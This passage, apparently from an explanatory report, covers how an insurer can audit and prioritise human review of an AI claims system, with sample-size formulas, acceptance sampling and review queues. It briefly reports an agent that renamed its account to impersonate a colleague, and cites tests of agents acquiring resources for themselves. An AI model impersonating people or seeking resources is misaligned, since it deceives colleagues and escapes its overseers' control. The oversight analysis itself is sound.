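The insurer can seed only the kinds of errors that somebody has already noticed. Errors nobody has noticed are likely to be harder to spot, so a seeded-error test will tend to overestimate the detection rate, which makes the corrected error rate too low.

Suppose 80 of the 100 seeded errors were simple, such as a payment above the policy limit, and 20 were hard, such as a misread exclusion. The reviewers found 72 of the simple errors and three of the hard ones. If half of the AI system's real errors are hard, the reviewers catch 52.5% of real errors, the average of 90% and 15%. The insurer's estimate of its error rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.4%. The interval of 66% to 82% does not include 52.5% because it allows for chance but not for an unrepresentative choice of seeded errors.

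Differences this large do occur. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another, and Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed the gap in their pilot. So the people who design a test may not be able to judge how hard its errors are to catch. The insurer should report detection separately for each type of error and weight the results by how often each type occurs in real claims. It should also replace the seeded errors when it installs a new version of its AI system, because the new version may make different mistakes.

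Seeded errors can also be too easy to catch because reviewers learn to recognise them. A test claim might have an old date, an unusual customer number or a document that reviewers have seen before. The insurer could ask reviewers afterwards to guess which claims were tests. If they guess better than chance, the measured detection rate is probably too high.

The surest check is to measure how many real errors reviewers catch. After the reviewers have checked a random set of claims, the insurer can have two other people decide each claim from scratch to find the errors, then count how many the reviewers had caught. But at a 1% error rate, even 7,200 claims, a full month's review capacity, would contain only about 72 errors. A smaller set could still show which types of error the AI system makes, and the insurer could then seed those types in the right proportions.

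## How many decisions an audit must sample

Once the hypothetical insurer knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can work out how many claims they must check to support a claim that the error rate is below a given limit. The calculation is simplest if the insurer first assumes that reviewers catch every error, then corrects for the share they miss.

### A sample with no errors

Suppose the insurer sets a rate limit of 0.1%. If the true error rate is *p*, a randomly chosen claim is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The insurer wants a sample so large that a system at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through it without an error:

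(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is approximately 3/*p*. With a limit of 0.1%, the exact formula gives 2,995 claims and the approximation gives 3,000. If reviewers check 2,995 random claims and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. At six minutes a claim, the audit would take about 300 of the reviewers' 4,800 hours.

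The 95% means that the audit method would pass a system at the limit only one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular system is within the limit, which also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before the audit.

The formula is for an unlimited number of claims, so it does not include volume. Adjusting for the actual number of claims in the month slightly reduces the sample required, because each claim checked leaves fewer unchecked.

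### Rate limits and count limits

Under a count limit of *K* errors a month, the permitted error rate is *K*/*V*, where *V* is the number of decisions. Substituting this for *p* gives:

*n* ≈ 3*V*/*K*

The sample now grows in proportion to volume. With a limit of 100 errors, a million claims need about 30,000 reviews and ten million need about 300,000. The figures in the table are a little lower because they are adjusted for the finite number of claims.

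| Claims a month | Sample for a rate limit of 0.1% | Sample for a count limit of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,588 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 2,950 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,990 | 29,500 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,994 | 295,000 |

Much of the dispute over audits comes from people assuming different limits, and each side is right about the limit it assumes. Someone who says that a few thousand reviews can support any volume of decisions is assuming a limit on the failure rate. Naito, who argues that review must keep pace with volume because serious failures add up, is in effect assuming a limit on the number of failures.

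Under a limit on the number of errors, reviewers must check the same share of decisions at every volume. If a month's decisions contain *K* errors and reviewers check a random share *f* of them, the probability that they miss every error is about (1 − *f*)^*K*. Keeping that probability to 5% requires checking about 3% of decisions when *K* is 100, 26% when *K* is 10 and 95% when *K* is 1. An organisation that can tolerate almost no errors must therefore review nearly every decision, so sampling saves it very little work.

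A rate limit makes sense when the AI system replaces people who would have made errors on the same cases. A count limit works better when the harm adds up across cases, as when fraudulent payments threaten the insurer's solvency or only a few staff can correct errors. The insurer could use a rate limit for small payments and a count limit for refusals of surgery.

Both samples must be larger if reviewers miss some errors. If reviewers detect a share *d* of errors, they find an error in a sampled claim with probability *pd*, and the sample becomes 3/(*pd*). At a detection rate of 75%, the insurer needs 40,000 reviews instead of 30,000. To be cautious, it could use the lower end of its measured interval, 66%, which gives about 45,000. If real errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones and reviewers catch only 52.5%, it needs about 57,000, more than the 48,000 its staff can check.

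Senior colleagues would also have to recheck each rejected claim. Otherwise, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would cause even a perfect system to fail a zero-error audit.

### Passing a bad system and failing a good one

An audit that allows no errors rarely passes a system that exceeds the limit, but it also fails many systems that meet it. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the insurer's limit, the chance of finding no errors in 2,995 claims is 0.9995^2,995, or about 22%, so the audit would fail the system about 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the system would need an error rate of about 0.0017%, or 1/58 of the limit.

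Quality engineers call the chance of passing a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. If the insurer's audit passes a bad batch, customers get more wrong decisions than the insurer promised. If it fails a good one, the insurer might withdraw a good system and give the claims to slower or less accurate staff, as in the storm example.

The insurer can reduce the second risk without increasing the first by checking more claims and allowing a few errors. When errors are rare, the number in a sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m* = *np*. The probability of finding no more than *c* errors is then:

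e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^*c*/*c*!)

Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives the number to use in place of 3.00.

| Errors allowed | Multiplier | Sample for a 0.1% limit | Chance of failing at half the limit | Chance of failing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 61% | 3% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 | 54% | 1% |

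Allowing two or three errors is enough if the system's error rate is far below the limit. If its error rate is half the limit, the insurer would have to allow 22 errors in about 31,400 claims to reduce the system's chance of failing the audit to 5%. That sample is more than ten times as large as the zero-error sample. Improving the system, or choosing a limit that it meets comfortably, often takes less work than reviewing so many claims.

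The 5% is a convention, and some organisations should be stricter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other. Its example is a regulator that considers deploying an unsafe AI model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. For this regulator, a test without failures would need at least 915 cases if the harm rate in question is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. That is about three times as many as 95% confidence requires.

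Companies that buy AI agents face the same two risks. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the AI company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough when people review some of its work. The researchers use one set of cases to choose which results people must review, then test that policy, unchanged, on a second set. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability reaches the target. Policies tuned to hit the target exactly tend to fail this test, so the researchers choose policies that exceed the target by five percentage points on the first set.

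Their trial used 375 clinical audit cases for the second test, and its main example set a reliability target of 76%. Even if an agent made no errors in 375 cases, the trial could only show that its error rate is below about 0.8%, which is too loose to show that it meets the insurer's limit of 0.1%.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have dealt with the same problem for about a century. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to limit how much defective material reached the buyer while minimizing the cost of inspection. In their method, now called acceptance sampling, inspectors divide products into lots, check a random sample from each and accept the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects.

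*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains the tables that the Bell telephone companies used. One example compares two plans for lots of 1,000 pieces, each with a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. If lots are usually 0.45% defective, a plan that allows no defects in the sample needs 75 pieces from each lot but fails 28.7% of the lots. A plan that allows two defects needs 170 pieces and fails 4.2%. Inspectors check every piece in a failed lot, so the plan with the smaller sample requires more inspection overall, an average of 340 pieces per lot against 205.

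Full inspection of failed lots also limits the average share of items that are defective after inspection, however bad the incoming lots are. Poor lots usually fail, and inspectors then remove their defects. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with lots of 2,000 items, samples of 50 and up to two defects allowed per sample. In that example, the average share cannot exceed about 2.7%.

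The insurer could treat each day's claims as a lot, but its reviewers would have time to recheck few lots in full. Rechecking one day's claims, about 33,000, would take 3,300 hours, more than two-thirds of the reviewers' monthly capacity. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never miss a defect, which is a much safer assumption for lamps than for insurance claims.

During the Second World War, the US military developed sampling schemes because it could not inspect all its munitions. Their descendant is an international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which also covers records and administrative procedures. Inspectors using the standard tighten or relax the sampling according to the results of earlier lots. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out the main steps:

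- Inspectors change from normal to tightened inspection if two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row.
- They return to normal inspection after five lots in a row pass.
- They stop sampling if five lots fail under tightened inspection.
- They may move to reduced inspection after a long run of good lots, but one failure returns them to normal.

Stopping protects the buyer, who no longer accepts lots based on a sample. An insurer that adopted the rule would need to decide in advance what its AI system may do once acceptance by sampling stops. An organisation that adopts only the normal plan loses much of the protection. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an acceptance quality limit of 1.5%, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a sample size of 125. Normal inspection allows up to five defects in that sample, and tightened inspection allows up to three. A lot in which 5% of items are defective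 would pass about 40% of the time under normal inspection and 12% under tightened inspection.

The acceptance quality limit is the worst average quality that the buyer regards as satisfactory, and the plans make lots of that quality likely to pass. A passing sample does not show with 95% confidence that the share of defects is below the limit, since a lot with more than three times that share has a good chance of passing. A plan with an acceptance quality limit of 0.1% would therefore not support a statement by the insurer that its error rate is below 0.1%. A better starting point is Part 2 of the series, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), which is for isolated lots and indexes its plans by the level of poor quality that they should reject.

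The 2026 edition of Part 1 lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots from a supplier with a consistently good record, which ISO intends as an incentive to maintain quality. Skipping audits is riskier with AI systems, because a software update can change thousands of decisions overnight, and the insurer might skip the audit right after an update, when it most needs one.

### Audits that continue until the evidence is sufficient

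Repeating a failed zero-error audit with another 2,995 claims gives the system another chance to pass by luck. A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each audit, so it has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. An insurer can safely extend an audit only if it planned the extension in advance.

Double sampling is a simple way to reduce the average number of items inspected. Inspectors take a small first sample, accept or reject the lot if the result is clear, and otherwise take a second sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 items with a double plan that takes 88 items and, if necessary, another 88. The two plans give almost the same protection, but if 1% of items are defective, the double plan needs about 106 items on average.

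A sequential test lets reviewers stop after any claim. Suppose an insurer wants to show that its error rate is below 0.1% and expects it to be about 0.02%. The score starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, because correct decisions are slightly more likely at an error rate of 0.02% than at 0.1%. Each error multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. The system passes when the score reaches 20.

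If the true error rate were 0.1% or higher, the score would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the audit continued. With no errors, the system passes after 3,743 claims, and each error adds about 2,000 more. A system with an error rate of 0.02% would eventually pass, after about 6,300 claims on average, whereas a zero-error audit would fail it 45% of the time. The insurer has to choose the expected rate carefully, because a system whose error rate is half the limit could need tens of thousands of claims under these settings.

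Manufacturers have a standard for sequential plans, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005). Researchers are now adapting the idea to AI. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which cheap AI judges assess every case and people check some of the cases within a fixed budget. The chance that a person checks a case may depend on the AI judges' assessments and on earlier results. The confidence limits remain valid no matter when the audit stops.

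Election officials use sequential tests in risk-limiting audits. In one type, the ballot-polling audit, they draw paper ballots at random and read the votes on them. If the reported winner has 55% of the vote in a two-way race, each ballot for the winner multiplies a running score by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The officials stop when the score reaches 20. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. When the reported result is right, they need about 600 ballots on average, however many people voted. If the winner has only 51%, they need about 15,000.

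A ballot-comparison audit is much more efficient because officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Suppose the machines' only possible mistake is recording a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. The result of the 55% race could then be wrong only if they had misread at least 5% of the ballots. By the zero-error formula, a sample of 59 ballots with no discrepancies is enough to rule that out, and 299 are enough for the 51% race.

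The insurer's audit should likewise compare individual decisions. If the insurer had staff decide a random sample of claims and compared only their refusal rate with the AI system's, it would need a large sample to detect a small difference. It could also miss errors that cancel out, such as 500 wrong refusals and 500 wrong payments.

The full count makes an election audit safe because officials always end with a well-supported result. The insurer cannot check a million claims by hand, so if its audit does not produce enough evidence, it has to give the AI system fewer claims or accept that it has not shown that the system meets the limit.

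### Sampling some claims more than others

So far every claim has had the same chance of selection. The insurer can often learn more by dividing claims into groups, which statisticians call strata, and sampling some groups more heavily. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ claims and the quantity being measured has a standard deviation of *S*ₕ within it, Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a total sample of *n*:

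*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ*N*ₕ*S*ₕ

For an error rate *p*ₕ, the standard deviation is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). Suppose the AI system gets 5% of the insurer's 40,000 high-risk claims wrong and 0.5% of the other 960,000. The standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.071. With 5,000 reviews, Neyman allocation assigns 570 to high-risk claims, compared with 200 under proportional sampling. Proportional sampling would need about 14% more reviews for the same precision, so the gain is modest.

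The gain is much greater if the insurer wants to estimate the money lost through errors. Suppose high-risk claims are worth $20,000 each, other claims are worth $200, and an error costs the full value. The standard deviations become about $4,360 and $14, and Neyman allocation assigns about 4,640 of the 5,000 reviews to high-risk claims. The insurer therefore has to decide what it wants to limit before dividing up the sample. It also has to guess the error rates, perhaps from a pilot, and should keep a minimum sample in every group. If it guessed that a group had no errors, the formula would assign it no reviews, and the insurer would not find out if the guess was wrong.

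If the insurer samples some claims at a higher rate than others, it must weight each error by the inverse of that claim's chance of selection. In the first example, each high-risk claim in the sample represents about 70 claims, and each of the others represents about 217. If reviewers find 28 errors among the high-risk claims and 22 among the rest, the estimated total is about 6,730 errors, or 0.67% of the million claims. Without the weights, the insurer would divide 50 errors by 5,000 reviews and get 1.0%.

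*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights in an audit that adjusts how many decisions people review. The AI system, or a separate checker, gives each decision a confidence score. People review every decision below a threshold and spot-check a small random share of those above it. If they spot-check 1%, each error they find there counts as 100, because about 99 similar errors have probably been missed. The threshold then rises, so people review more decisions.

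One version of the method limits errors that escape review to a share *α* of all decisions. After *T* decisions, the expected share is at most:

*α* + (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*T*

Here *γ* is the spot-check rate and *η* is the step size, which controls how far the threshold moves after each result. With *α* at 0.1%, *γ* at 1% and *η* at 0.001, the bound is 0.21% after a million claims and about 0.11% after 12 million. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor or the system's behaviour changes, which is a considerable advantage over a fixed sample. But it limits only the expected share of errors, and does not give 95% confidence about a particular month. It also assumes the reviewer is always right.

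The method does not limit the reviewers' workload. If the confidence scores are uninformative or the AI system gets worse, the threshold may rise until more claims need review than the staff can handle. An insurer with a fixed number of reviewers would then have to run fewer claims through the system to keep the guarantee.

### Sampling by value

Financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every pound, rather than every payment, the same chance of selection. Suppose a public agency pays £500 million in benefits and can tolerate £1 million in overpayments. The tolerable error is 0.2% of the money, so the zero-error formula gives a sample of 3/0.002, or about 1,500 items.

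To draw the sample, auditors divide £500 million by 1,500 to get an interval of about £333,000. They list the payments with a running total, choose a random pound within the first interval, and select the payments that contain that pound and every 333,000th pound after it. A payment of £33,300 has a 10% chance of selection, and one of £333 has a 0.1% chance. Auditors are certain to check any payment larger than the interval. If they find no overpayments in the sample, the agency can be 95% confident that total overpayments are below £1 million.

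A fixed tolerance in pounds works like a count limit. If the agency's spending doubled to £1 billion and it still tolerated only £1 million in overpayments, it would need to sample about 3,000 items. If the tolerance rose in line with spending, 1,500 would still be enough.

The method is poor at finding underpayments and cannot find wrongful refusals at all, because a refused claim contains no pounds to select. It therefore suits an organisation that wants to protect its own money. An insurer that used it alone could report excellent results while its AI system turned away thousands of customers with valid claims. To find those errors, the insurer must draw a separate sample of refusals, based on the amount claimed if it wants to give larger claims more weight.

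### Languages and other groups

An AI system can meet an overall error limit while treating one group badly. Suppose 2% of the insurer's claims are in Welsh and the system gets 4% of them wrong. These errors add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the system could still meet the 0.1% limit. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 60 in Welsh. Even if the system got all 60 right, the sample could not support a limit below about 5% for Welsh claims.

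To support the 0.1% limit for each language separately, the insurer must review 2,995 claims in each. With ten languages, that is almost 30,000 reviews a month, about as many as it needs to support a limit of 100 errors across all one million claims.

Even this does not give 95% confidence about all ten languages together. If the system were exactly at the limit in every language, there would be a 40% chance that at least one wrongly passed. To cut that chance to 5%, the insurer could allow each language only a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing, which raises the multiplier from 3.00 to 5.30. The ten samples would then total about 53,000 claims, more than the reviewers can check.

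In a very small group, a limit on the error rate works much like a limit on the number of errors. If customers submit 4,000 claims a month in one language, an error rate of 0.1% means four errors, and reviewers would have to check about 2,110 claims to be confident of finding at least one. The insurer could combine several months of claims if the system had not changed, set a looser limit for the group, or have people review every claim in the group.

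Large platforms have less excuse for not auditing each language. If TikTok's automated removals in the EU have an error rate of 2.4%, as its figures imply, a sample of about 7,900 of the 105 million removals in a half-year would have a 95% chance of confirming that the rate is below 3%. Separate samples for the 24 official EU languages would total about 190,000 removals. Reviewing them at 90 seconds each would take less than 0.2% of the time of TikTok's EU moderators, if each has 120 productive hours a month. Independent experts would take longer over each removal, but paying them for even ten times as long would be affordable. The more likely obstacle is finding enough qualified people in the smaller languages.

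Reviewers can also save time by checking cases in batches, but this weakens the evidence if errors within a batch are correlated. Suppose the insurer draws 300 business customers at random and checks ten claims from each. If the correlation between errors on the same customer's claims is 0.2, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 3,000 claims provide only as much information as about 1,070 claims drawn separately. Chatrath and colleagues similarly note that running an AI agent several times on one case does not produce several independent cases.

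### Sampling the decisions that take effect

The sample has to come from the decisions that customers receive, which may differ from the AI system's output if people or software filter it. If the insurer sends uncertain claims to staff and lets the system settle the rest, an audit of all the system's suggestions would not accurately describe either group of claims.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies this to choosing a rule for releasing AI answers without review. In a pilot, experts evaluate the answers that each candidate rule would release. The method tests all the rules together because, out of many, one may look good by luck. It then picks the rule that would automate the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers within a limit.

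*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) shows that auditing the wrong sample can be badly misleading. The paper examines AI models used in place of laboratory tests to predict which of many candidate designs will work best. In one comparison, two models had error rates of 24.7% and 25.2% on randomly drawn designs, but the designs selected by one never failed and those selected by the other always did. An audit of the selected designs can distinguish the two models. Verifying that no more than 1% of selected designs fail takes about 300 checks, close to what the zero-error formula predicts.

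Tasks with several steps are harder to sample because an AI agent may be able to try again after failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines tests in which an agent never completes a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. The same result supports different conclusions depending on whether an agent that fails must start over or can retry from where it was. The insurer would have a similar problem if customers could resubmit a refused claim until the system paid it. The error rate per submission would understate the chance that the system eventually pays a claim wrongly.

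### Starting again after an update

An audit of one version of an AI system is not statistical evidence about the next version. Dodge and Romig advised inspectors not to combine products made under different conditions, and ISO requires separate sampling for each production process. A new model, revised instructions or a different tool for reading documents can change how the insurer's system decides claims. Chatrath and colleagues propose rerunning the agent and the whole qualification after any such material change, or if the agent starts to handle a different population of cases.

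If the insurer updated the system halfway through the month, a random sample from the whole month would still estimate the average error rate, but it would not show whether the current version meets the limit. Suppose the old version made no errors on 500,000 claims and the new version got 0.15% of the next 500,000 wrong. The month's average would be 0.075%, which is within the limit, even though the new version exceeds it.

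If the insurer wants separate evidence for each version, frequent updates increase the review load just as growing volume does. Under a 0.1% limit, monthly updates require 2,995 reviews a month, weekly updates about 12,000, and daily updates about 90,000, almost twice what the reviewers can check. Kazim's objection to sampled audits therefore holds for this insurer if it updates daily, but not if it updates monthly.

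If reviewers have already established the right answers for 3,000 old claims, the insurer can run the new version on those claims and have people check only the decisions that differ from the answers. This can quickly catch a bad update before it affects any customer, but the test will be too easy if the developers have used those claims to improve the system. The old claims may also differ from those that arrive after a storm or a change in policy wording, so the insurer would still need a fresh sample once the new version is in use.

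## Deciding which cases people review first

A sampling audit shows the hypothetical insurer how often its AI system is wrong, but it corrects few of the errors. If the system wrongly decides 1% of the month's million claims, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of the 10,000 errors, and the rest still reach customers. A review queue holds selected decisions until a person has checked them, so reviewers can stop errors before they take effect. If the same 3,000 reviews went to claims where the system had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, reviewers would see about 600 errors instead of 30.

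Checking first matters most when nobody can undo the harm later, as when a customer goes without an operation after a wrong refusal.

AI agents can do irreversible things even in routine office work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its changes to outside systems, and the agent may then repeat a payment it has already made. An AI model labelled the runs, which came from research collections, so the proportions are only a rough guide to other work.

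Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. It took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who had to check only such changes would have had two actions to review.

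### Building a priority score

When reviewers cannot check everything, they should start where a minute of their time prevents the most harm:

priority = (probability of error × severity × chance that review corrects the error) / review minutes

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score of this form. Suppose three claims are waiting for one of the insurer's reviewers. The AI system would pay the spoiled-food claim and the liability claim and refuse the roof claim.

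| | Spoiled food | Roof repair | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence | 70% | 96% | 80% |
| Probability of error | 30% | 4% | 20% |
| Severity | $300 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss | $90 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Chance that review corrects an error | 90% | 75% | 15% |
| Expected loss prevented | $81 | $600 | $300 |
| Review minutes | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Loss prevented per minute | $20 | $50 | $10 |

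An insurer that sorted by AI confidence alone would review the spoiled-food claim first, then the liability claim, then the roof claim. If it also weighed severity, the liability claim would come first because its expected loss is the largest. But that claim depends on what two drivers did at a junction, and the file contains little evidence, so a reviewer would probably not find the error. Taking the chance of finding the error into account puts the roof claim first. Taking review time into account then moves the spoiled-food claim ahead of the liability claim, because it takes only four minutes to review.

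Reviewing the two claims with the highest scores takes 16 minutes and prevents an expected loss of $681, while reviewing the two with the lowest confidence takes 34 minutes and prevents $381. Reviewers cost the insurer $1 a minute, so a claim that scores less than $1 is not worth reviewing on cost alone.

The AI system's decision can be unsafe even when its score is low. The liability claim still has an expected loss of $2,000, and the insurer should probably send it to an investigator who can interview witnesses.

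Severity is the hardest factor to set. It has to include the customer's losses, or a wrong refusal would count as a saving. It should leave out harm that the insurer would repair later, since review before action prevents only the harm that would otherwise remain. It should also be measured in proportion to the harm, because on a scale of one to five, five trivial errors would count as much as one that makes a family lose its home.

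The insurer can use its seeded errors to estimate, for each type, the chance that reviewers will correct an error. The score also leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers overturn. Where errors are rare, these can outweigh the errors reviewers correct, which is another reason for reviewers to spend their time at the top of the queue.

Park and colleagues tested their score on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and only a fifth of the 720 could be reviewed. Sorting by risk alone and by the full score picked out almost the same number of wrong answers. But there was enough evidence to correct about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by the full score, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk alone.

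The gain came from reviewing fewer of the errors that were hard to correct. In a typical run, none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence ranked high enough for review. Weighted by severity, the share of errors left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. Park and colleagues also assumed the chances of correction instead of measuring them with human reviewers. When they raised the values underlying these chances by 0.2 on a scale from zero to one, the advantage disappeared. An insurer that guesses at these chances may therefore do no better than one that sorts by risk.

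### When the AI system is confidently wrong

The probability of error in the table is 100% minus the AI system's confidence. This calculation is accurate only if the system is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 96% of the claims to which it assigns 96% confidence should be correct.

If the system were overconfident and gave the roof claim a confidence of 99.6%, the claim's score would fall from $50 a minute to $5. The claim would move from first place to last, even though the real chance of error had not changed.

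The insurer can check calibration by reviewing a random sample of claims from each confidence band and counting the system's errors. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 claims on which the system was at least 99% confident and find that it got 30 wrong. The insurer should then use an error probability of 3% for that band. This makes the scores more accurate on average, but it doesn't identify which claims in the band the system got wrong.

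An AI system's confidence can help people decide which cases to review first only if it is lower on wrong decisions than on right ones. A system that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for sorting cases because it is the same for every case.

The trial of READY, Scale AI's method for qualifying AI agents, shows how much it matters which cases people review first. Each agent answered questions about patients' records and stated its confidence, and people were to review any answer whose confidence fell below a threshold. Chatrath and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases without review and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify at 76% reliability, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%.

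Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. If someone picked one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is:

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Here *c* is the share of answers released without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that people get right, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed was 90%. Sonnet 5 reached a reliability of 85.6% on the test cases, which implies that about 84% of its released answers were right. GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%, which implies 78%. Sonnet 5 also needed less review.

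If the same gap applied to the insurer's million claims, GPT-5.4's decisions would require 96,000 more reviews a month than Sonnet 5's, twice as many as the insurer's staff can do. An organisation that chose between the two models by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

However, nobody reviewed the cases, and the assumed 90% accuracy for reviewers may be too high. A threshold sends people the cases that are difficult for the agent, which may also be difficult for people. GPT-5.4 would no longer have qualified if reviewers had resolved fewer than about 81% of these cases correctly, and Sonnet 5 if they had resolved fewer than 68%. The assumption also means that more review could never raise reliability above 90%.

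The amount of review needed to meet a single target can also be misleading. Two other models, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better than MiniMax's did. But people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases to meet the target, and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Many of Qwen's answers had the same stated confidence, so the nearest available threshold sent far more cases to people than the target required.

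Google's Gemini models had an extreme form of this problem, giving 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed everything. About a quarter of its answers were wrong even in the half of cases where its confidence was highest. The insurer would need to sort such a system's output by some other signal, like the type of claim, missing documents or disagreement with a second model.

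### Tiers and deadlines

Even with an accurate score, what reviewers check depends on how busy they are. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error and decides whether to check it properly. The reviewer does so only if the probability of error exceeds a threshold:

π* = *θ*/(*κK*)

*K* is the cost of an error that escapes, *κ* is how quickly review reduces the risk, and *θ* is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, *θ* rises, and so does the threshold, the chance of error above which a draft gets a proper check. In one of their examples, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 25% chance of error would get a proper check before the shift but not after it.

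The figures are illustrative. Even alert, careful reviewers would check less when there is more to find, because each one is sensibly saving time for other cases. A volume cap reduces *θ* itself, because when fewer claims are waiting, a minute of review delays fewer customers.

The insurer can also create a tier of claims that people must review whatever their score. This protects customers when the score is wrong, as it would be for the roof claim if the AI system were overconfident. The tier should include the novel cases that Reid and colleagues would send to people, because an AI system's past record is weak evidence of how well it will decide cases unlike any it has handled. Suppose the insurer divides its claims as follows.

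| Claims | Number a month | Human review | Reviewer hours | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusals | 10,000 | All, at 12 minutes each | 2,000 | The claim stays open and a manager reassigns it |
| Large, suspicious or uncertain payments | 30,000 | The 20,000 with the highest scores, at six minutes each | 2,000 | The insurer pays |
| Other payments | 960,000 | None before payment | 0 | Not applicable |
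| Random check of claims not reviewed above | 3,000 of 970,000 | All, after payment, at six minutes each | 300 | The check continues |

This takes 4,300 of the 4,800 reviewer hours and leaves 500 for busy weeks. People review every proposed refusal, so the score affects only the order in which they do it. They can review only some of the 30,000 risky payments, so there the score also determines which ones are never reviewed.

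The score does not include the time left before a decision takes effect. If the spoiled-food payment goes out in ten minutes and the roof refusal goes out tomorrow, the reviewer should check the payment first, despite its lower score, because there will still be time to check the refusal.

Ranking gets urgent cases reviewed sooner, but it also makes low-priority cases wait longer. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays with arrival and reading times from a German university hospital. When radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival, patients with a collapsed lung waited 80 minutes on average for a report. When an AI system moved urgent cases forward, the average fell to 36 minutes.

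But the AI system missed 18% of collapsed lungs and sent those X-rays towards the back of the queue. The longest wait for a patient with a collapsed lung rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. Making the AI more sensitive, so that it missed only 5%, produced more false alarms, which filled the front of the queue, and the longest wait rose to more than 21 hours.

Baltruschat and colleagues then added a form of ageing, which moved any X-ray that passed a maximum wait to the front of the queue. The longest wait for a collapsed lung fell to about 16 hours, while the average rose by only three minutes. For several other conditions, the longest wait was still well above what it had been when X-rays were read in order of arrival, so ageing reduced the damage from the AI's mistakes but did not remove it.

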